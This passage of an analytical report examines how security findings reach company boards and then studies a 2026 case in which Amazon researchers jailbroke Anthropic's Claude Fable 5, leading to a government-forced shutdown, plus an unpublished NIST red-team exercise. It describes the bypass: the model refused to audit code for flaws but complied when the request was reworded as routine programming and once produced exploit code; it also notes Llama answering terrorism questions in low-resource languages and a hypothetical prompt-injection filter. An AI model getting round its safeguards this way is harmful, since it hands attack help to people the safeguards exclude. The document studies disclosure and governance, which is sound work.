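| Opdenbusch and colleagues | 6 executives, 4 non-executive directors, 5 CISOs and 3 consultants, all in the UK, in 2021 | Introductions from advisers to a research programme that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-funds, then from interviewees | The NCSC, Lloyd's Register Foundation and German research funds |
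| Lowry and colleagues | 20 directors (5 with security expertise), 11 security executives and 7 consultants | Interviewees introduced others | Virginia Tech's business college and a Virginia state cyber initiative |
| Barre and colleagues | 11 CISOs: 7 Dutch-based, 3 in Belgium, 1 in the UK | People the researchers could easily reach | No funder named |
| IANS survey | 17 directors, plus 663 North American CISOs from a separate pay and budget survey | Not stated for the directors | No outside funder named |

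None of these studies used a random sample. People who agree to discuss security with a researcher are probably more interested in it than those who refuse, and about a third of the people Opdenbusch and colleagues approached declined or didn't reply. The typical board may therefore handle security reports less carefully than the boards in these studies.

### Who translates for the board

Most of the CISOs in the British study reported to the head of IT and rarely dealt with the board directly, though they often presented to a risk or audit committee. One CISO wrote material for the chief financial officer to present, and thought this worked well because the finance chief removed the jargon and put the risks in a wider business context. But the finance chief wasn't technical, and the CISO heard the directors' questions only afterwards.

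Other companies give the CISO less direct contact with the board. One executive who chairs several boards wants to hear about security from the chief executive, and sees it as a problem if the chief executive can't explain it. A CISO said some chief executives looked horrified when asked how often their own CISO briefed the board.

If the email company worked this way, someone who had never seen the test results would have to answer the directors' questions about "mitigation in place".

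Boards also tend to treat security as a question about money. Most of the people Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed said that setting the budget was the only security decision their boards took part in. Directors ask the CISO whether the company is spending enough, and if the answer is yes, they move on. One CISO had to explain that they needed less money and more challenging questions. The email finding requires a choice between a two-week delay and a period of risk, which a board that asked only about the budget would never discuss.

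The CISOs in the study didn't know how much detail to give. One sometimes heard that a report was too detailed and at other times got very specific questions about a tiny part of it. Another described talking to boards as trial and error. Directors and executives also wanted different things. One director wanted a chart of lines going up and down, with a price for correcting them, while another wanted to hear about data losses and near misses. One executive thought a board discussing antivirus tools already had a problem.

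Some directors avoid asking questions for fear of looking ignorant. Opdenbusch and colleagues conclude that this gives CISOs power over the board, since they or their bosses choose what the directors see and few directors can tell what is missing. That conclusion may overstate how powerful the CISOs feel, because many of them struggled to be understood. One CISO arranged training for the directors so that they would ask harder questions.

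### Questions without follow-ups

Lowry and colleagues explain how a board can do everything that good practice requires and still oversee security only in form. Good practice is for directors to receive regular reports from the CISO and ask questions about them. Directors without expertise do both, but most of the experts in the study said that they ask things like "How are we doing?", or whether an attack in the news could happen to their company. An expert director said that some rely on lists of questions from professional bodies without fully understanding them.

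A director who can't judge the CISO's answer can't ask the next question, and a consultant told the researchers that the second through fifth questions are the ones that matter. A director at the email company could easily ask whether the assistant is safe from hidden instructions and be told that a filter blocks them. The director would need some knowledge to then ask how many different messages the engineers tried.

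Directors without security expertise also depend on the CISO to teach them about security, and sometimes to tell them what a good security programme looks like. One CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask the CISO. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, because the person under scrutiny sets its terms. At another company, a director with security expertise pushed for an independent review, and the CISO admitted that without this pressure the company might never have started measuring its progress properly.

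The two groups of directors disagreed about how much expertise matters. All five expert directors, and 12 of 13 executives and consultants, said that it substantially affects the questions a director asks. Only 3 of 13 non-expert directors agreed, and 8 said it made no real difference. As Lowry and colleagues acknowledge, each group's answer favors its own background. One non-expert director invited the company's CISO to join the interview and said that an expert on the board wouldn't improve oversight. The CISO disagreed, and said that an expert would make it more structured and thorough. The CISO's view is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because CISOs have little selfish reason to ask for a tougher supervisor.

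The study doesn't show whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer breaches or fix flaws sooner, a question the researchers leave to future work. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that security oversight could help researchers study AI oversight, where technical knowledge matters similarly.

### Who filters a finding, and why

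Some reports to the board make things look better than the facts support. A CISO told Lowry and colleagues that a former head of IT had always wanted performance to look as good as possible, so they told the board that the plan was on track when the work was going less smoothly. The next head of IT refused to show the board figures that made the company's security spending look inefficient. Twelve of the 16 executives and consultants considered this kind of filtering a concern.

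Several non-expert directors doubted that CISOs commonly hide serious weaknesses. One argued that hiding them would be self-defeating, because a CISO who reports a serious weakness can use it to ask for more money. That is probably right for many ordinary weaknesses. It is less convincing for a flaw in a product three weeks from launch, where reporting it plainly would delay colleagues' work and might not win the CISO any extra budget.

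To check how common filtering is, the researchers surveyed 33 more CISOs through a professional network run by the research company Gartner. They asked what percentage of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their bosses look better. The median answer was 40%, and only one person answered zero. Asking about other people makes it easier to be frank, but it means nobody described their own reports. Only 2% of the people invited replied, and those who had seen a lot of filtering may have been more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that CISOs believe filtering happens, but it doesn't reliably show how common it is.

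Interviews are a good way to find out who changes a finding and what they hoped to gain. Researchers running an experiment with an invented scenario would not have learned that a head of IT gave instructions to present the plan favourably. But interviews can't show that a particular wording caused a decision. Suppose a director says that the board approved the email assistant because the report said "mitigation in place". The board might have approved it anyway, perhaps because a competitor was about to launch, and the director may have come up with the explanation later. To find out, researchers would need an experiment that compared the board's decision with that of a similar board that read "2 of 50 attacks still got through".

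### Why amber means different things

All 11 CISOs in the study by Barre and colleagues used traffic-light reports as their main way of reporting security risks to the board. These reports mark little or no risk green, high risk red, and anything in between amber. The CISOs value the format's clarity, and one said that directors push aside any risk that doesn't come with a colour.

Amber ratings cause confusion because the CISO combines two judgements, how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, into one colour. The directors see only the colour, so each has to guess the judgements behind it. Barre and colleagues argue that directors' guesses depend on how close the threat feels.

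This idea comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail. An event can feel distant because it is in the future, happens somewhere else, affects other people or seems unlikely. A director reads an amber rating as almost green if the threat feels distant and as almost red if it feels close.

Suppose the email company's board sees an amber mark beside "email assistant". One director knows that an outside supplier provides the underlying model, assumes the supplier deals with such problems, and is not worried. Another, who also sits on the board of a firm that recently lost files to a scam email, wants to stop the launch. Both see the same rating, so neither has an obvious reason to ask what the other thinks it means.

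The CISOs gave real examples of both reactions. Directors told one CISO that a risk rated amber because of a supplier was outside their scope. Another CISO's board kept postponing discussion of amber risks. At the other extreme, a board was ready to end all new technology projects after the Log4j flaw became public.

Amber also covers situations that call for different responses. It can mean a frequent problem that does little harm, which a company might reasonably accept, or a rare problem that would do great harm, where the company should limit the possible damage. It can also mean that nobody has tested enough to know, which is closest to the truth about the email filter, and the sensible response then is to test more. A short note beside the colour ("2 of 50 attacks got through; one message tried") would show the board which kind of amber it was looking at. The rating behind the colour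 is also uncertain, since analysts often disagree about severity.

Some of the board reactions that Barre and colleagues describe as biases may have been reasonable. When a company in the same industry is attacked, directors learn something about their own company's chances of being attacked, and it makes sense for them to worry more. Ending every technology project would be an overreaction in most companies, but one board asked "Does this also apply to us?", which is a good question. The study has no independent measure of the risks, so it can't establish that the boards misjudged them.

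The researchers also did not interview any directors, and they described each bias to the CISOs before asking about it. Ten of the 11 CISOs recognised the tendency to avoid unclear risks, but it is easy to recognise a bias in one's board after hearing it described. Their examples come from different boards at different times, so none shows two directors at the same meeting interpreting one amber rating in opposite ways. Barre and colleagues do not claim cause and effect. They plan an experiment that will present the same kind of risk in abstract terms to some people and in concrete terms to others.

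Some CISOs already change how close a risk feels to their board. One reminds directors of NotPetya, a cyberattack that hit Rotterdam, so that they see such an attack as something that could happen to them. This may be fair when a board is ignoring a real danger. But a CISO can also use such comparisons to make the same amber rating more or less alarming without changing any fact in the report, and a director without expertise would struggle to tell a fair comparison from a misleading one.

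### Thirty minutes, and 17 directors

Regular reporting is now normal. In the IANS survey, 95% of CISOs said they gave the board regular updates, and 60% dealt with the full board rather than just a committee. This is partly because US law has required public companies since 2023 to disclose how their boards oversee security risk.

CISOs get little time with their boards. Among those who report quarterly, 51% get 15 to 30 minutes and another quarter get less than 15, according to IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders, but are they being heard?* If the email company's CISO took all twelve items on the launch-meeting page to a board in half an hour, each would get two and a half minutes, including questions. Dave MacKinnon, security chief at the software company N-able, now has 90 minutes a quarter with a committee, up from 30 about four years ago. Nick Kakolowski of IANS thinks a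 meeting's length matters less than how CISOs use it, and recommends putting routine measurements in the background papers to leave time for questions.

IANS also reports that 53% of directors think reporting on the impact of new threats needs improvement. That is nine of only 17 directors surveyed, and if one of the nine had answered differently, the figure would have been 47%. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 74%.

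In IANS's *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026), 14 of the 17 directors were satisfied with reports on regulation, while eight wanted better reports on AI and other new technology. The difference is plausible, since regulations come with deadlines and checklists that AI flaws lack. But satisfied directors aren't necessarily well informed, as the confident non-experts in the study by Lowry and colleagues showed.

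The three publishers all sell help to CISOs or directors, so they benefit from finding that the two groups need to communicate better. Opdenbusch and colleagues disregard consulting firms' surveys of boards for this reason, and because the firms don't disclose their methods. IANS did at least publish the number of directors in its sample, so readers can tell that "53%" means nine people. A news story that left out the sample size would make the figure look like a finding about boards in general.

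A larger survey had similar results. In 2025, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) in the US asked directors how important it was for their boards to get better security reports from management. According to NACD's *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*, 43% of 158 public-company directors and 56% of 85 private-company directors answered "very" or "extremely" important. The survey doesn't establish what would make a report better.

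### The directors' handbook

NACD published the fifth edition of the handbook in 2026 with the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group. The handbook advises boards to ask management for a report in the same format at least every quarter, and immediately after a serious incident. The report should use business terms, show how risks have changed over time, and translate technical measurements into probable financial losses. Directors should then compare those losses with the company's risk appetite, the amount of risk the board has agreed to accept.

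Much of this advice is sensible. A fixed format would make it harder for a CISO to drop an embarrassing figure between quarters, because directors would notice the gap. The handbook also tells boards to get unfiltered reports from the CISO and to ask what nobody is reporting, which addresses the problem Lowry and colleagues found.

The evidence for this format is thinner. In the handbook's introduction, NACD calls its six principles "independently validated" and says they have improved security budgets and results, but it cites no study there. Opdenbusch and colleagues point out that security experts have devised many measurements for management, but that no research has tested whether boards find them helpful. NACD's survey shows demand for better reports, but it doesn't show that this format improves decisions.

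The advice also comes largely from the people boards are supposed to oversee. Security chiefs make up most of the Internet Security Alliance's board, and the alliance's president was the handbook's main author. Two CISOs wrote the chapter on measurements with the president of SAFE Security, who founded the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for estimating security risk in money. These contributors know the subject well, and NACD also consulted several directors. But this is close to circular governance across an industry, and a director who uses the handbook's questions may be asking what CISOs would like boards to ask.

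Another chapter has a sample report with a heat map that ranks the company's top five risks by likelihood and impact. A heat map has the same weakness as a traffic light unless somebody adds the numbers, which the chapter recommends "if possible". The sample measurements include how many critical flaws are more than 30 days old and how many staff click on fake phishing emails. None would cover the email finding, because it is neither a critical flaw nor an incident. The CISO would have to mention it under "emerging threats", where the sample report has entries for possible impact and proposed action.

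### Putting a price on the email flaw

Few of the security chiefs in these interviews seem to use the financial models that NACD recommends. All 11 in the study by Barre and colleagues relied mainly on colours. Only three of the 18 people in the British study saw parallels between security and their industry's usual ways of managing risk. Seven mentioned risk appetite, but none explained how a board had decided on the right level.

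A bank can estimate losses on new loans from thousands of old ones. A financial-services director told Opdenbusch and colleagues that security didn't easily fit such methods, although the industry has since adapted its framework for market and credit risk. A company launching an AI email assistant has no comparable history, but it can still estimate its yearly loss by multiplying the number of customers attackers target in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds, the chance that a stolen file does damage, and the cost of that damage. The figures below are invented, except for two of the success rates. The middle rate is the filter's 2 in 50, and the highest is the 12 in 50 that the tester got before the filter existed.

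| | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers targeted in a year | 50 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Attacks that succeed | 1% | 4% | 24% |
| Stolen files that do damage | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of each damaging theft | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Expected loss in a year** | **$2,500** | **$100,000** | **$2.4 million** |

The highest estimate is almost a thousand times the lowest, even though the last two assumptions are the same throughout. A CISO who reported only "$100,000" would make the risk look far better understood than it is. The figure could also mislead directors more than an amber mark does, because they are used to treating sums of money as the result of careful accounting. NACD tells boards to ask for plausible ranges and the likelihood of each loss, but an honest range for the total here might be so wide that a director would learn little from it.

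The calculation is still useful because it shows which inputs are guesses. The engineers can improve one of them within days by trying many reworded messages against the filter, but testing can't reveal how many criminals will attack. Unlike a colour rating, the calculation also accounts for how long the company is exposed. If the confirmation step arrives two weeks after launch and stops nearly all thefts, the company is exposed for only two weeks of the year. If attacks are spread evenly over the year, the middle estimate for that period is about $4,000 and the high one about $92,000. An executive could compare those sums with the cost of a two-week delay, and ask what happens if the engineers finish late and the tester publishes the flaw first, 39 days after launch.

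## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5

Company boards discuss security findings in private, so researchers have to rely on what directors and CISOs remember afterwards. In June 2026, a US government decision about an AI jailbreak left a much fuller public record. Researchers at Amazon had got past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. Amazon told senior officials, and about a day later Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The people involved have since given their versions in blog posts, social media posts and leaks to reporters. Most of the leakers were anonymous, and nearly all had a side in the dispute.

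### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding flaws in their own software. Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. At the launch it also said that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

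*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards almost at once and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions instead told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback on the model.

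Either way, Anthropic had the finding for at most two days before the government heard about it. Vendors of ordinary software normally get weeks or months to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, but that convention covers publication, and Amazon published nothing.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but offered no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls with officials that day.

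At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried Fable every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

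According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and changed its safeguards. CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes not good enough, the same official said, and Anthropic made more. On 26 June Lutnick let a listed group of organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

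### What the researchers got the model to do

Outsiders know Amazon's report mainly through people who have read it, such as Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic asked her to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to examine the code for security problems but complied when the researchers reworded the request as an ordinary programming task. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

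Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, but that the information was "still a long way from dangerous", according to GeekWire, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

On 12 June, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had identified a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited.

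That code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris mentions, because a script that checks a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix should stop. A programmer would call it a test, but an attacker could run the same script against an unpatched machine. The company's first statement left out the demonstration, which is probably the part of the report an official would most want to know about.

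Anthropic's rules treat the two parts of the finding differently. The company lists repairing known flaws among harmless uses that its filters should not block, and developing exploits among high-risk uses, which it means to block until it can check who is asking.

During those weeks Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight weaker models that Anthropic named for the second test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

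These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic ran them itself and didn't say how many attempts each model needed, but its conclusion fits what Moussouris and Morris said. The tests are much weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted, and one would expect a weaker model to find such flaws too. The tests leave open whether the same rewording would get Fable to find serious flaws that weaker models miss, which is what an official worried about Mythos would want to know.

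The US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the published account gives no results. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". That can be true even if the safeguards missed one technique and the first attempt to block it fell short. Both accounts of CAISI's opinion are second-hand, one from Anthropic and the other from an unnamed official.

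### Four descriptions of one finding

| Description | Who gave it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| A "national security threat" | The government, in its call of 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic. Other unnamed sources used the phrase to Axios | What the researchers had got the model to do |
| A report from a "highly credible trusted partner" | David Sacks, a White House adviser, on X that weekend | What the partner had found |
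| "A potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" | Anthropic, in its statement of 12 June | The exploit demonstration |
| A response "way out of line with what's actually in the research report" | Moussouris, to Axios | Anything officials knew from other sources |

All four could be accurate. A credible partner can report a narrow jailbreak, and a narrow jailbreak can threaten national security if the one thing it unlocks is dangerous enough. "Narrow" describes how many kinds of request the technique works on, not how much harm might follow. The model's name could also mislead. On the day of the shutdown, an administration official said another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Fable is a version of Mythos, so this wasn't exactly wrong. But most people in Washington knew Mythos as the model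 Anthropic thought too dangerous to release, so "somebody has jailbroken Mythos" would sound far worse to them than "somebody got Fable to repair known flaws".

Officials also objected to Anthropic's response, a complaint that didn't depend on severity. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access "rather than dismissing as isolated". Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

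Anthropic's tests on weaker models don't resolve this complaint, because they suggest that the company was right to call the finding minor, but not that it had checked carefully before saying so. An official who hears "this is minor" from a company three days after a launch can't quickly tell whether the judgement is sound or overconfident. By its own account, Anthropic made the argument about other models on the phone. It could have helped by also sending officials the comparison in writing that afternoon, with the exploit demonstration included.

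### What CJS would make of it

Anthropic drafted CJS, its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, because of this dispute, so nobody could have used it on 12 June. It still helps separate what the public knows about the finding from what it doesn't.

| Axis | Published facts | Likely score | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration | 0 | Whether the technique would also expose flaws that only Fable can find |
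| Breadth | Worked on known and planted flaws, in at least four programs, for one kind of task | Above 0 | How many types of flaw it covered, and whether it would help with other stages of an attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The request was ordinary, but making scripts from the output took several manual steps | Somewhere in the middle | How often the request worked and how long the manual steps took |
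| Discoverability | Amazon had kept the technique private, but any programmer might type something similar | 0 or full marks | Whether anybody else had already used it |

With a capability gain of 0, the scoring stops at CJS-0. The other rows matter only if a rater gives the technique at least one point for what it might expose beyond the examples in the report. That rater could easily end up two or three bands higher, because the request was simple and worked on several programs.

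The discoverability row shows a gap in the draft. On 11 June the technique seemed to qualify both for 0, because a trusted reporter was keeping it confidential, and for full marks, because it was so easy to find that it might as well have been public. Within days only full marks made sense, because the press had described the technique.

Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the same ability lets programmers repair their software. She meant this as a reason to leave the model alone, but under CJS the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the rating. The draft does not make clear whether raters can raise a finding that has already stopped at zero.

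A bigger difficulty is that the rating here depends on capability gain, which was also the basis of Anthropic's defence. An official who had rejected that defence on 12 June would not be persuaded by a zero on the company's new scale. A rating from CAISI, with the test results attached, would have settled more of the dispute.

CNAS also wrote that officials had received reports of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one. If the other companies had different techniques, rating Amazon's report alone would understate what officials were worried about.

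### Why the government acted

The words "national security threat" might have been enough to trigger the shutdown, since people who hear that phrase expect a drastic response. However, officials also heard a milder description before they acted. Amodei told them on the phone that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that would remove all the safeguards, but Cai and Haslett report that Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were unmoved. This suggests that the right technical label may not calm a worried official, though the officials had already met and formed a view by then. To influence their decision, a label probably has to be in the first account they hear.

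Anthropic's earlier warnings may have mattered more than anyone's wording that week. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the company had spent months stressing how dangerous Mythos-class models were, and then had to argue that existing models could do much the same. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. On that reasoning, any jailbreak of a Mythos-class model is serious, regardless of what the report on it contains.

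Jassy had unusual standing as a messenger. The model stayed up after Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, but it was down a day after Jassy told Bessent. This doesn't show how much the messenger mattered, because Bessent also had different powers and worries from Anthropic's staff. But a researcher without a chief executive to make the call would be very unlikely to have reached the treasury secretary that afternoon. When Sacks defended the decision, he also stressed how credible the source was.

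Amazon had reasons both to give the warning and to withhold it. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, and it sells access to Claude through its cloud service. A shutdown hurts both the investment and the sales, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. Amazon also has many cloud customers, including governments, who would suffer from AI-assisted attacks, and it had reason to want a record of having spoken up. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

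People close to Amazon also told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. If so, the decision to restrict one company did not reflect his wider concern. At least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, so Jassy may not be solely responsible for the decision.

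Officials seem to have had written evidence as well as the calls. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", a phrase CNAS repeated, but in the same statement Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Axios's sources say that Amazon shared the report with officials, and a White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at the findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

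Nobody has produced a written judgement of how severe the finding was and why. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story, reports that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter relied on a 2018 export-control law. The risk behind the letter, as Dawn's headline describes it, is general enough to apply to any powerful model. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations, review process and criteria for restricting models, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office.

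Two sentences might have improved Friday's calls: "Fable refused to look for flaws in test code but found and fixed them when we reworded the request, and in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. We have not checked whether other models do the same." Both sides could then have spent the 90 minutes running the same code through GPT-5.5, though it is unclear whether officials would have waited for the result.

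Officials and Anthropic had been quarrelling for months. Earlier in the year the company had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export controls.

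A more recent dispute about Mythos seems a better explanation. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to the model. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, about a week before Fable came out. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before the launch. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the telecoms firm as soon as the government asked, without any such threat.

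The form of the order fits this history better than it fits Amazon's finding. The finding concerned a way round Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to trusted partners. The order restricted foreigners, though an American criminal could use the technique just as well. Both features make sense if officials were mainly worried about who had access to Mythos. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reports one source's claim that officials suspected a China-linked group of having got into the model. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Officials may also have chosen an export control simply because it was the quickest legal tool available, and cared more about its effect than its logic.

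Personal dislike explains less than some of the coverage suggests. Officials complained that Anthropic had enlisted Moussouris, whom they considered a "radical Democrat". Axios places this after the models were shut down, so it can't have caused the shutdown, though it may have made the talks harder. Moussouris sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduces. Her views on export controls were well known, though, because she had spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive security work, so a company choosing her as a reviewer would have known what to expect.

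Anthropic had the most to lose from a severe rating. It had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to list its shares. That is a strong reason to treat the word "narrow" with some suspicion, although outsiders who had seen the report mostly agreed with that description.

The officials may also have been right to be careful. They had a report from a company that knew the model well, and the model's maker had said that its hacking skills were dangerous. They knew that others might find the same technique. A pause could be undone in a few weeks, unlike a serious cyberattack. By their account, they asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort". They lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique,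 as one would expect if the technique was the problem. The administration was later cautious with OpenAI too, requiring a preview of GPT-5.6 before its wider release, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The case against this defence is that it requires the danger to be greater than that of models already on sale, which officials could have checked quickly. About 80 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report when they signed, so the letter is evidence about AI models in general but little evidence about this finding. Some criticism came from people who usually support such controls. Jimmy Goodrich, an expert at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it barred even Canadians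 and Britons at Anthropic from doing their research (Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026). The government had also worked with Anthropic on testing Fable and, according to sources close to the company, did not object to its release.

The case can't show how much the caller's prominence, the strong wording or officials' distrust of the company each mattered, because nobody can rerun that week with one of them changed. The accounts also disagree on simple facts. Two officials said Amodei was hard to reach on Friday because he was at a wellness retreat, and Anthropic called this "absolutely false".

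The case shows that a finding which independent readers considered minor can take a widely used model offline within about a day, and that a developer's technical distinctions may not slow this down. The reporting best supports the explanation that officials who already distrusted Anthropic over access to Mythos, and already had export controls in mind, received a warning from a source they couldn't easily ignore. They may well have been sincerely acting out of precaution, but if the same report had concerned a company they trusted, a phone call and a promise to fix the problem would probably have been enough.

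### What the fix cost

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the filter stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Like the email company's 2 in 50, this figure applies to an attack the engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work against a new wording.

Anthropic admitted that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Some extra false alarms were almost unavoidable, because the technique consisted of a request that programmers make all the time. If, to use invented numbers, one in 10,000 such requests came from an attacker, and the filter blocked 99% of malicious requests and 1% of honest ones, it would block about 100 honest requests for every malicious one. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to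 fix the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders, and the extra false alarms partly support her prediction.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, whose publisher discloses a connection to Amazon's board, reports that some users said Fable had become worse within days of its return, with more restrictions on coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions. User complaints are a poor measure of how much a model has changed, but Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding tasks would go to a weaker model. The company said it would try to separate misuse from legitimate requests more accurately in the following weeks.

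That weaker model is Claude Opus 4.8, which now receives the requests that the filter blocks. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable found in the report and produce the same exploit demonstration. So for those flaws, the filter may do little more than pass an attacker's request to another model that can answer it. The filter protects the public only to the extent that Fable, with the same technique, would have found flaws that Opus 4.8 can't. If the government's testers measured that difference, the result would show whether the false alarms were justified.

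## Other findings that were discounted, delayed or withheld

Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 reached the treasury secretary within two days of the model's release. Other findings have taken much longer to reach the people who could have used them, and some never did.

### 139 methods and no public report

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The targets were Meta's language model Llama, Synthesia's avatar generator, Anote's platform for building AI models, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns. The teams used NIST's risk framework as their guide.

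According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, testers found 139 new ways past AI systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems gave out personal data or advice on cyberattacks. The testers also found some of the framework's categories too vague to use.

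The participants wrote all this up, but NIST never published it. One of them points out in *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post on a Williams College site, that the date was January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to WIRED in August 2025.

The count of 139 is a poor measure of how serious the flaws were. It comes to about three and a half methods per person and depends on what the testers treated as one method, since asking Llama the same question in four languages could count as one or four. The vendors had representatives at the event, so they probably heard about the flaws in their own products. Other developers, whose models may have the same weakness in Gujarati, lost out, as did anyone using a framework that the testers had found partly unworkable.

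Wording can't explain this outcome, because the intended readers never saw the report. Politics is the leading explanation, in at least three versions. WIRED's sources said NIST held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspects hostility to work on diversity. Another theory is that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee also said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the change of government may have stopped a report that was already in trouble. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

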